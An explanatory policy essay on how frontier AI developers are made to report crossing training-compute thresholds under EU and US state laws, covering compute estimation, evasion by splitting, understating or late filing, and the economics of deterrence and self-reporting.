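# Making frontier AI developers report when they cross regulatory thresholds

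## What a threshold report is and how it can fail

A threshold report is a notice that an AI developer must give a public authority when one of its models, or the firm itself, passes a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act has required such notices since August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with thresholds of their own. Most of the thresholds concern the computation used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and the three states set theirs at 10^26. The states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

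Duties of this kind are much older than AI. Merging companies notify competition authorities of large deals, and factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. An authority that cannot monitor every firm sets a threshold and requires firms above it to report. A firm usually knows it has crossed the threshold before the authority does, and it may prefer not to disclose this.

### Training compute

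An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

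Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Reaching the EU limit in a single week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching the state limit would take ten times as many. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, computing cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and any computing outside the main training run.

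### Why lawmakers count operations

The argument for using compute starts from scaling laws. As developers put more compute into training, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, and a model with fewer errors tends to be better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it. So the compute total gives a rough idea of which models might be dangerous before anyone has tested them.

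Other measures track danger more closely, but compute is easier to work with. Developers plan their chips and budgets well ahead, so they can estimate the total before training begins. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could compare a declared total with those bills without seeing the model's design or its data. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. And since large runs are expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

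Compute, however, is only loosely related to risk. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and each of these correlations is loose. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute a given capability requires; the Institute for Law & AI's article cites estimates that they contribute the equivalent of doubling the training budget every nine months. Some dangerous models are also small. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When its users had it search for the most toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers will miss models like that.

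Training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability since lawmakers chose their thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to models that do much of their computing while answering a question, and to training data generated by other models. In 2024, Koessler and Heim, who also co-wrote the 2025 study, wanted regulators to count only the main "pre-training" run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute. The 2025 study instead recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters, an approach that fits current practice better.

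Both papers would still use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would leave the choice of safety measures to later testing. Under this approach, a threshold report is not an admission that a model is dangerous. That probably makes evasion easier to excuse inside a firm, since reporting burdens the firm before anyone has shown that the model could cause harm.

### Compute, capability and size of firm

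The trigger is the fact that starts the duty to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, suggests judging a possible trigger by when its value becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

A compute trigger works well on timing, for the reasons above. A capability trigger, such as a model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, more directly measures the potential for harm that concerns lawmakers. But nobody knows the score until the model exists, evaluators have no agreed testing method, and a developer could train its model to do badly on a known test.

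Experts disagree about whether risk evaluations or compute totals are easier to check from outside. Bommasani and colleagues note that an outsider may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, but checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. The Institute for Law & AI's article finds evaluations much harder to verify, because different evaluators reach different results and need deep access to the model. Both points hold. A repeated test can show that a model has a capability, but a poor score is weak evidence that it lacks one. A compute total has a definite value, but checking it requires access to the records.

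A size trigger uses a fact about the firm, such as revenue or headcount. Revenue is comparatively easy to check, since firms keep accounts for other purposes, but it gives little information about the model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic size limits. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, while some enormous firms in other industries are only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues treat the number of users as a separate kind of trigger because it measures a model's impact and is known only after release.

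The laws in force mix these. In the EU, the legal test is capability. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The state laws use compute to define a frontier developer and add revenue to define a large one. A developer far above 10^26 FLOP with revenue of $490 million would escape the heavier state duties because of its revenue alone.

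### How many models the limits catch

A fixed limit covers more models every year because developers keep training bigger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. It then projects total spending on compute and divides it among models of different sizes according to the 2017 to 2023 pattern. The table gives its median forecasts for the cumulative number of released models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

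| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are not forecasts of how many reports will arrive, partly because some of the models will be available only in China, where EU and US rules do not apply to them.

A second forecast from May 2025, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI, gave similar numbers, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its slow and fast scenarios for 2027 gave about 10 and 80. Both forecasts extrapolate from a database that Epoch AI maintains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

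Actual counts have fallen short of the forecasts. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, with data from mid-2025, has 33 entries, plus 22 models that its researchers could not confidently rule out. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that "only a handful" of models exceeded the higher limit. If that is right, the forecasts were too high. But a law firm's passing remark is weak evidence, and few developers publish their training compute, so the count may be low only because developers have not disclosed it.

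An authority that follows five models can get to know each developer, but one that follows eighty has more work and must take more of what developers report on trust. A threshold that moved with the technology would avoid this growth in the number of models. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest one would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change through 2028.

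### What a report sets in motion

Filing the notice takes little effort, so a firm that wants to avoid it is more likely trying to avoid the consequences of having its model classified. In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission also publishes a list of such models, so the public learns of the classification.

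The state laws impose their own duties on developers that cross the threshold, however they give notice. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists fees and assessments, and dates the first audits to 2028. Civil penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small compared with a training run that costs $70 million, though fines are only part of what a firm must consider.

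Reporting also invites scrutiny, because officials who know about a model can ask questions about it, and the burden of answering them isn't fixed. A firm may also worry that news of an unreleased model will reach its competitors.

A developer that reports crossing a threshold can still dispute that its model is risky. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider may include arguments with its notice to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject those arguments.

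### Why the authority depends on the developer's word

The evidence of a crossing is in the developer's planning documents and computer logs. A cloud provider may hold some of it if the developer rents its chips, but the authority normally has none.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but only roughly. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI's researchers often infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for one model, DeepSeek-V2. A language model with an inferred total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore easily be below the EU limit. Such an estimate could justify a question from a regulator, but it would hardly prove a breach. Developers are not making estimation easier. When Erben and colleagues looked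 at the new reasoning models of several leading firms, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute.

The Commission can still designate a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, but it has to become aware of the model first. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let firms decide for themselves whether they were covered. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which a firm files nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

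### Splitting, understating and late filing

A threshold report can fail in three main ways. The examples here are invented.

**Splitting** means dividing one activity into parts that each stay under the limit. Suppose a developer wants a model that needs 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, in a state where the limit is 10^26. One subsidiary trains the model using 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to a sister company, which supplies the remaining 0.6 × 10^26. Each company counts its share as a separate model below the limit, although the finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Lawmakers can address this with an aggregation rule, which adds related activities together before comparing them with the limit.

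**Understating** means giving, or keeping on record, a figure lower than the true one. For example, a developer's logs show that a run in Europe used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A manager enters a lower rate of chip use than the logs show in the calculation the firm keeps on file, and the total comes out at 9 × 10^24. The firm doesn't notify the Commission, and if an official asks, it can hand over the false calculation.

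**Late filing** includes missing the deadline and delaying the finding that would start the reporting period. The EU allows two weeks from when the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. A developer might commit in March to a training run that can only end above the limit, while its managers tell staff not to work out the total until training finishes in August. If it files ten days after that, it is on time by its own count, but the Commission has lost five months in which it could have prepared.

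From outside, training a smaller model to stay below a threshold can look much like false reporting. A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the state duties has hidden nothing, and if Heim and Koessler are right, the resulting model is weaker and generally less risky. The developer may recover some of the lost performance by spending more compute on each answer. If so, lawmakers set the threshold in the wrong place, but the developer has not filed a false report.

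The other failure is an honest counting error. There is no standard method for measuring training compute, so careful engineers could arrive at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP by one reasonable method and 1.02 × 10^26 by another. A firm that relies on the lower figure and files nothing may be wrong without having deceived anyone. Across many firms, honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, so some developers would report unnecessarily, whereas deliberate understating only lowers the figures.

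A cluster of models just under a limit, which economists call bunching, does not by itself show misconduct, because firms can produce it by training smaller models, splitting projects or reporting false totals. To tell these apart, an authority needs evidence of what the firm knew and when, such as an early budget with a higher total or a transfer between subsidiaries whose only purpose is to stay under the limit.

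## When a firm gains by reporting

Proving that a firm hid a threshold crossing deters other firms only if the penalty is larger than what the firm saved by not reporting. Economists have studied this comparison since the 1960s, mainly for crime, tax and pollution, and most of their results apply to threshold reports with some adjustment.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more, on average, than other uses of the same time and money. Deterrence depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Offenders who care only about averages respond to the product of the two, so a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters them as well as a 50% chance of a $2 million fine. Detection costs public money, while a fine only transfers money, so in theory the cheapest policy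 is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. Becker saw practical objections, including that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

### The condition for filing on time

Suppose a developer's model has crossed a threshold. Filing a report brings on duties and scrutiny that cost the firm c in total. If the firm keeps quiet, the authority finds out with probability p. It then imposes a penalty F, and the firm has to take on the duties anyway, so silence costs p(F + c) on average. Filing costs no more than silence when

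c ≤ p(F + c), or equivalently F ≥ c(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds against detection. If the odds are nine to one against, the penalty has to be nine times the cost of the duties. The table applies the formula to an assumed c of $50 million.

| Detection probability | Smallest penalty that makes filing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
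| 50% | $50 million |
| 75% | $17 million |
| 90% | $5.6 million |
| 99% | $0.5 million |

New York's law sets a fine of $1,000 a day, which comes to $365,000 after a year. Rearranged, the formula requires p to be at least c/(c + F), which here is 50/50.365, so the fine deters only if the chance of detection exceeds 99%. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would require a 98% chance of detection to deter.

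These results depend heavily on c, which counts only the extra cost of reporting. For a developer that already evaluates and protects its models for its own reasons, that might be $1 million or less, in which case a $1 million fine is enough if the chance of detection is 50%. Small fines may therefore be enough to get careful developers to report, but not the developers that would have to change their practices the most.

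The formula also assumes that a firm saves nothing by starting its duties late, but a developer that hides a model for a year may never have to pay for the evaluations it skipped that year. If hiding lets it permanently avoid a share s of the cost, the required penalty rises by sc. With an even chance of detection and s at 40%, F has to be $70 million instead of $50 million.

Penalties at the top of the table are hard to impose. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the economics of pollution enforcement, attributes this to statutory caps, political limits and the firm's limited wealth. A firm can also reduce its liability by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, as researchers have documented in the United States. If a subsidiary with $20 million in assets trains the model, it can pay at most $20 million of a $450 million penalty, and the rest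 goes unpaid unless the law holds the parent company liable. Firms also hire lawyers to reduce what they pay, and Heyes describes models in which higher fines mostly lead to more litigation. F should therefore be the amount the firm expects to pay.

### Confessing a breach and reporting a crossing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends Becker's model to let violators confess. In a hypothetical example, 30 out of 100 factories have had an illegal spill. Each factory has a 20% chance of being inspected and the fine is $10 million, so a factory with a spill faces an expected fine of $2 million.

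The authority now lets factories confess and pay a fixed $2 million, or a dollar less. Factories that stay silent are still inspected at the same rate and fined the full $10 million if caught. All thirty confess, because confessing costs no more than the fine they would expect if they stayed silent. Deterrence stays the same, because a factory deciding whether to spend money on preventing spills still compares that spending with an expected $2 million fine. Inspectors now visit 14 of the 70 silent factories instead of 20 out of 100. Factories that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking the full fine.

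If every guilty factory has confessed, inspectors will find nothing on the 14 visits, and an authority short of money will be tempted to cancel them. Once factories expect the visits to be cancelled, they stop confessing. The arrangement therefore works only if inspectors keep checking firms that are probably innocent.

The firm in this model has broken the law, so the authority can offer to reduce its fine if it reports. A developer that crosses a compute threshold has done nothing unlawful, and reporting costs it c because of duties that lawmakers set for safety reasons. An authority can lower c only by weakening those duties, which are the purpose of the law. Otherwise, it has to adjust p and F.

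A high F does less unintended harm here than in ordinary enforcement, though, because lawmakers aren't trying to discourage firms from training large models, and a firm that files on time never pays F. It can still harm a developer that miscounts in good faith. Heyes notes that when an authority may punish innocent firms by mistake, some firms go beyond what the law requires. A developer with a count just under the limit, worried about a $450 million penalty, might file unnecessarily or train a smaller model. This is a reason to reserve the largest penalties for firms that knew they had crossed the limit.

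### What else honest reports change

In Malik's 1993 model, which Heyes summarises, inspections can be wrong and penalties cost money to impose. With self-reporting, the authority audits firms less often but punishes them more often, because confessions lead to penalties too. Whether society gains depends partly on whether auditing or punishing costs more. With threshold reports, the authority similarly saves on searching for models, but each report gives it another model to supervise.

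Other advantages come after the report. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), firms that report always clean up harm that can still be repaired, while firms that don't report clean it up only if an authority catches them. Securing a model against theft is a rough equivalent for AI. If the duty to secure a model starts with the report, a developer can leave the model exposed for as long as it stays silent. The comparison is weaker for developers that would secure a valuable model anyway.

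Many firms seemed to obey emission limits even though they could expect only small penalties for breaking them. Livernois and McKenna studied this puzzle in *Truth or Consequences?* (1996 working paper, final version 1999) and showed that lower fines for breaking the limit can raise compliance. Heyes explains the mechanism with a pollution-control machine that has come unplugged. A firm that reports the fault must plug the machine back in. If the fine for the fault is heavy, firms conceal it and the machine stays off. Livernois and McKenna found that, under plausible conditions, the cheapest way to hold pollution at a given level is to set no fine for the fault itself while still punishing concealment.

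A simplified version of their argument fits the formula above. Let N be the fine for the fault and k the cost of repair, and let E be the extra fine for hiding it. Honesty costs N + k, and concealment costs p(N + k + E) on average, so firms report when

E ≥ (N + k)(1 − p)/p.

The cost of reporting now includes N, the fine for the original fault. Threshold laws already set N at zero because crossing the threshold is legal, which leaves only k, the burden of the duties. A legislature that cannot raise penalties could still get more truthful reports by phasing in the most expensive duties some time after the filing, but protection would be weaker in the meantime.

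Honest reporting doesn't guarantee less harm. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, modelled industries with few firms, whereas earlier work had assumed many small ones. In their model, every firm that causes harm reports it, and self-reporting always improves overall welfare. But in concentrated industries, firms can spend less on preventing harm than they would without self-reporting if an audit costs the same for a large firm as for a small one. The result reverses if audit costs grow with the size of the firm. Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, so developers might report fully and still put less effort into safety than they would without self-reporting. However, the model concerns pollution from ordinary production and assumes a fixed amount of harm per unit, so its result is better treated as a possible risk for AI than as a prediction.

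### Hiding the evidence, or never collecting it

The basic formula treats p as fixed, but a firm can pay to lower it. Suppose c is $50 million, F is $60 million and p is 50%. Staying silent costs $55 million on average, which is more than c, so the firm files. But if the firm can cut p to 20% by spending $5 million to spread a training run across several cloud accounts, silence costs an average of $5 million plus 20% of $110 million, or $27 million, and the firm stays silent. The authority would have to raise F above $175 million to make filing cheaper.

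Innes showed in a 2001 paper that self-reporting reduces spending on concealment, since a firm that plans to report has nothing to hide. This happens only when penalties are high enough to make reporting the better choice. Below that level, a higher fine may give firms more reason to spend on concealment.

Heyes had earlier modelled firms that can make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by adding clean sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to pick the dirty one. Firms invested more in this when inspections were more frequent and less when they were more thorough. For AI, this favours examining a few developers' computer logs in depth over sending every developer a short questionnaire each quarter.

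A firm may also avoid finding out whether it has anything to report. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines companies that are liable for everything their staff do wrong. In one example, a firm that doesn't monitor its staff has five offences, each with a one in five chance of detection. If the penalty for each detected offence is F, the firm's expected penalty is 5 × 1/5 × F = F. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two, partly because the firm's records can become evidence against it. The expected penalty rises to 1.5F, and the firm also bears the cost of monitoring. The firm is therefore better off not monitoring, and increasing F makes the difference larger.

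The incentive is worse for a threshold report. Monitoring at least prevented two offences in the example, but keeping a running total of training compute prevents no crossings and only creates evidence of them. Arlen and Kraakman propose making liability depend on whether the firm met its duty to monitor. If the expected penalty for failing to monitor is twice the cost of monitoring, and firms that monitor owe nothing for the offences they miss, a firm saves money by monitoring.

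The equivalent for AI is a separate duty to keep a running total of compute, with a penalty for failing to keep it even if the model is below the threshold. An inspector can check whether records exist much more easily than whether a firm secretly knew its total. Courts still have to decide what counts as adequate records, and Arlen and Kraakman concede that a vague or badly chosen standard produces too much monitoring or too little. Compute is one of the easier cases, since developers budget for chips anyway. A developer can avoid testing a model for a dangerous ability much more easily than it can avoid tracking compute.

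### Whom to check

An authority can raise p without spending more if it chooses its targets well. In a 1985 paper, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde modelled a tax office that announces an income cut-off, then audits everyone who reports an income below it and no one who reports an income above it. If taxes and fines are fixed amounts, this rule secures truthful reports at least as cheaply as random audits, because anyone who wants to understate their income has to report a figure below the cut-off and will be audited.

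For a compute threshold, a low figure or a missing report is suspicious. Suppose 40 developers have enough chips to cross the limit and the authority can do eight full checks a year. If it checks at random, p is 20% and the penalty has to be $200 million when c is $50 million. If 20 developers have filed and the authority checks only the other 20, p rises to 40% and a penalty of $75 million is enough.

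The tax office starts with a list of taxpayers and a figure from each. An AI authority may have neither, because developers below the threshold usually file nothing, and most firms that file nothing are far below it. The authority could require every developer above, say, a third of the threshold to declare its total, and then concentrate its audits on totals just below the threshold. This works only if the authority commits to the audits in advance, because, as with Kaplow and Shavell's inspections, they look pointless once deterrence succeeds.

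### The late filer's problem

Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning applies directly to a firm that has missed the deadline because, unlike a firm deciding on the first day whether to report, it has a breach to confess.

A flat fine works badly at this stage. Once a firm has decided to break a rule, only the additional penalty for going further affects how far it goes. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Under a flat fine, a firm that stays silent for another month owes nothing more. A fine that grows by d each day fixes this for a firm that intends to file, provided d exceeds the value to the firm of a day's delay.

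The growing fine has a side effect. Let t be the number of days since the deadline. Coming forward costs c + dt for certain. Silence risks that sum plus an extra penalty K for concealment, but only with probability p. If c stays the same over time, the firm comes forward when

K ≥ (c + dt)(1 − p)/p.

Suppose c is $50 million, p is 25%, the fine grows by $100,000 a day and K is $200 million. On the first day, the firm files because K exceeds the $150 million needed to make filing worthwhile. Each day of delay raises that minimum by $300,000, so it passes $200 million after about 167 days. From then on, the firm does better by staying hidden, and its incentive to do so keeps growing. This could easily happen to a firm that made an honest mistake and discovered it half a year later.

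New York's fine of $1,000 a day is too small to create this trap, but it's also too small to make firms report sooner. US merger law fines late filers tens of thousands of dollars a day, which is closer to the range where both effects matter.

Leniency can persuade a firm to report after it has missed the deadline. After 300 days, the firm in the example would owe $30 million in daily fines if it came forward, while staying silent would cost it $20 million on average. If the authority forgives a third of the fine, reporting costs no more than silence, and the firm will report. The US Environmental Protection Agency applies the same logic in its policy of reducing penalties for firms that disclose and correct their own violations.

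But firms will learn about the discount in advance. The largest bill this firm would still come forward to pay grows by only $25,000 a day, a quarter of the official rate. If a day's delay is worth $40,000 to the firm, then after day 167 it gains by waiting a little longer before it reports. A discount with a closing date avoids this, as long as firms believe the authority won't offer another.

Raising K is probably the better solution where the law allows it. With K at $260 million, the firm in the example would remain willing to report for a full year without any discount, and the daily fine would still apply in full. Arlen and Kraakman also advise against complete immunity. They would reduce the penalty for firms that monitor and report but keep a substantial part of it, so that these firms still bear the cost of the harm they cause. In a reporting law, complete immunity would let a firm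 keep whatever it gained by delaying its report without paying any penalty.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that firms care only about average cost, so it makes no difference whether they face $450 million at 10% or $50 million at 50%. A cautious firm would fear the larger sum more. But Becker reported a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one. Neither observation is based on AI developers. A young company that will fail unless its next model succeeds may hardly be deterred by a remote chance of ruin, whereas an established firm has more to lose. If lawmakers have to choose, raising p seems safer than raising the penalty.

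Firms also have to guess p. With a penalty of $100 million and duties costing $50 million, a developer files if it thinks the chance of detection is above one in three. If the true chance is 50% but managers believe it is 20%, they won't file, even though the penalty is large enough. A new law has almost no enforcement record to learn from, so a single well-publicised investigation could change every developer's estimate. In some of the models in Heyes's survey, regulators deliberately vary their enforcement, with short bursts of intense activity. That might suit an authority with few staff, though a patient firm could use the quiet periods to hide.

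Reputation adds to the penalty. If exposure would cost the firm R in lost business, the condition becomes F + R ≥ c(1 − p)/p. At a detection probability of 25%, an R of $100 million lowers the required fine from $150 million to $50 million. Arlen and Kraakman point out that market penalties are larger for some offences than others, and customers tend to react when they are the victims. Failing to report does no obvious harm to a developer's customers, so R may be modest unless those customers include governments. Reputation can also change c. A developer may welcome a public classification of its model as among the most capable, or fear that the label will hurt sales.

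Repeated dealings may matter more than either, and they could help explain why firms often seem to comply more than the fines would predict. Heyes reports that Connecticut regulators recorded about 800 air pollution violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. In a 1988 model, Winston Harrington showed how firms might comply much of the time even when penalties are this rare and small. The regulator is lenient with firms that passed their last inspection and threatens the others with the maximum penalty, so a firm that has failed complies in order to get back into the lenient group. A developer that reports a new model every few months has a similar relationship to protect. Some firms also report honestly whatever the incentives. Economists who estimate how reporting depends on enforcement typically find that some of it would continue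 with no enforcement at all.

However, some of this apparent compliance may not be real, because regulators usually list a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the pollution sources officially in full compliance with air limits really were. If figures like that were typical, Harrington's puzzle would be much smaller, so an AI authority shouldn't take a lack of known violations as evidence that low fines work.

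Arlen and Kraakman worry most about the assumption that a firm acts as one person. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may gain from reporting a false compute total even when the company loses, and may have left before anyone checks. Shareholders who didn't know about the false report then bear the fine. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that such conflicts of interest explain most wrongdoing by publicly held companies. Raising F gives the company more reason to supervise its managers but doesn't penalize them directly, so Arlen and Kraakman discuss penalties for individual supervisors and rewards for employees who report wrongdoing.

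Staff can also make concealment harder. If 20 employees know the true total and each has an independent 3% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 46%, and with c at $50 million the required penalty is $60 million. If only five employees know, the chance falls to 14% and the required penalty rises to about $300 million. A firm that intends to hide a crossing therefore has a reason to tell few people the total, and requiring several people to sign the calculation makes that harder.

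## How training compute is counted

Staff who sign a compute total can calculate it from the model's design or from the chips that trained it, and either calculation takes one line. Deciding which work to include in the total is harder, and it can change the result more than any measurement error.

### Two estimates of the same run

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips first run the model forwards to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

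C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10^12 parameters that learns from 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The other estimate uses the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, U is the share of that peak they achieve and L is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose the same developer used 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and ran them at 40% of peak for 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days. The product is again 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

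Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data and for each other's results. Erben and colleagues put their usual speed at 20% to 60% of the peak. In the example, that range gives totals from 6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, so an outsider who knows only the size of the cluster and the dates of the run can't tell whether the run passed 10^26.

The second estimate helps because it draws on different records. If the developer's records show 30% use instead of 40%, the chip-based total drops to 9 × 10^25, which is under the limit, even though the chip count and dates are still correct. But the first formula still gives 1.2 × 10^26. To make it agree, someone would also have to change the number of parameters or tokens, which engineers record for other purposes.

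A gap between the two estimates is rarely conclusive by itself. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published detail and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The gap in the example is smaller, at 1.33. An authority that saw both figures could reasonably ask for the chips' usage logs, but it couldn't infer fraud from them alone. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and compare their geometric mean, the square root of their product, with the limit. In the example the mean is 1.04 × 10^26, just over the limit. Understating one estimate by a quarter lowers the mean by only 13%.

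The first formula omits the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Counting every parameter of a "mixture-of-experts" model causes a larger error, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 10^12 parameters but uses a tenth of them at a time, P is 10^11, and using 10^12 would overstate the compute tenfold. In the second formula, the peak speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the peak, so using the peak for the wrong precision can make the total wrong by a factor of two.

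Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate as the main method for regulators. It works for any training technique and doesn't require a developer to disclose the model's design. But it can't separate two activities that share a chip, which is a problem when a law counts only one of them.

### How accurate the figure has to be

The fullest official counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. But the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act according to the guidelines, so a developer that counts differently takes a risk.

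A developer may use either method but has to document the method, assumptions and uncertainties. In the developer's best judgement, the actual compute has to be within 30% of the reported estimate. The Commission allows this much error partly because developers should make their first estimate before the main training run begins.

With a 30% margin of error, a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU limit of 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the limit. The Commission goes by the estimate. A developer has to notify the Commission if its estimate is above the limit, and has to keep monitoring its use of compute if the estimate is below.

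The margin covers only honest uncertainty. A manager who enters 30% when the logged figure is 40% isn't using best judgement, whatever the size of the resulting error. In the worked example, the true total is 33% above the false one, so the figure would fail the test, but a slightly smaller falsification would look like an ordinary estimate. An inspector would learn more from the documented assumptions, which they can compare with the logs, than from the total.

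### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's preamble gives pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples of work that counts. The Commission turned this into a general rule that, apart from listed exceptions, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular all compute that directly updates its parameters.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the main alternative to this approach, which is to count nearly everything a developer spends on a project. They worry that developers will move work that used to count into any activity that is exempt. They mainly criticize a 2024 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of major AI companies. They say the brief recommends counting only end-to-end training, leaving out abandoned branches, and letting the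 method of calculation vary with context. They agree with the Forum that developers should be free to use reasonable approximations.

**Failed runs.** The Commission doesn't count compute spent on work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research or a failed experiment whose results the developer throws away. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned experiments, which they compare to insights from earlier research, and would count only the final run. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several candidates and keep the best one, so training the rejected candidates was part of producing the model. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the compute used to reach that copy counts under any of these rules, because the earlier work survives in the parameters.

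Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any output the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. The discarded samples can account for most of the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If both models are the same size and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. The 90 discarded samples account for 180 of those 260 units.

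Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because the data could train any model and auditors may not be able to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble includes this compute. Casper and colleagues would exempt free public data and models, except those the developer itself released shortly before the project, such as within the previous six months.

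**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning updates parameters, so it counts under both the Commission's rule and Erben and colleagues' rule. The annex has no entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and learns to do more of what scored well. The parameter updates clearly count, and the Commission's general rule should also cover the attempts, because the model learns from them.

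When a model learns by trial and error, generating its attempts can take far more compute than updating the model on them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both the generation and the learning.

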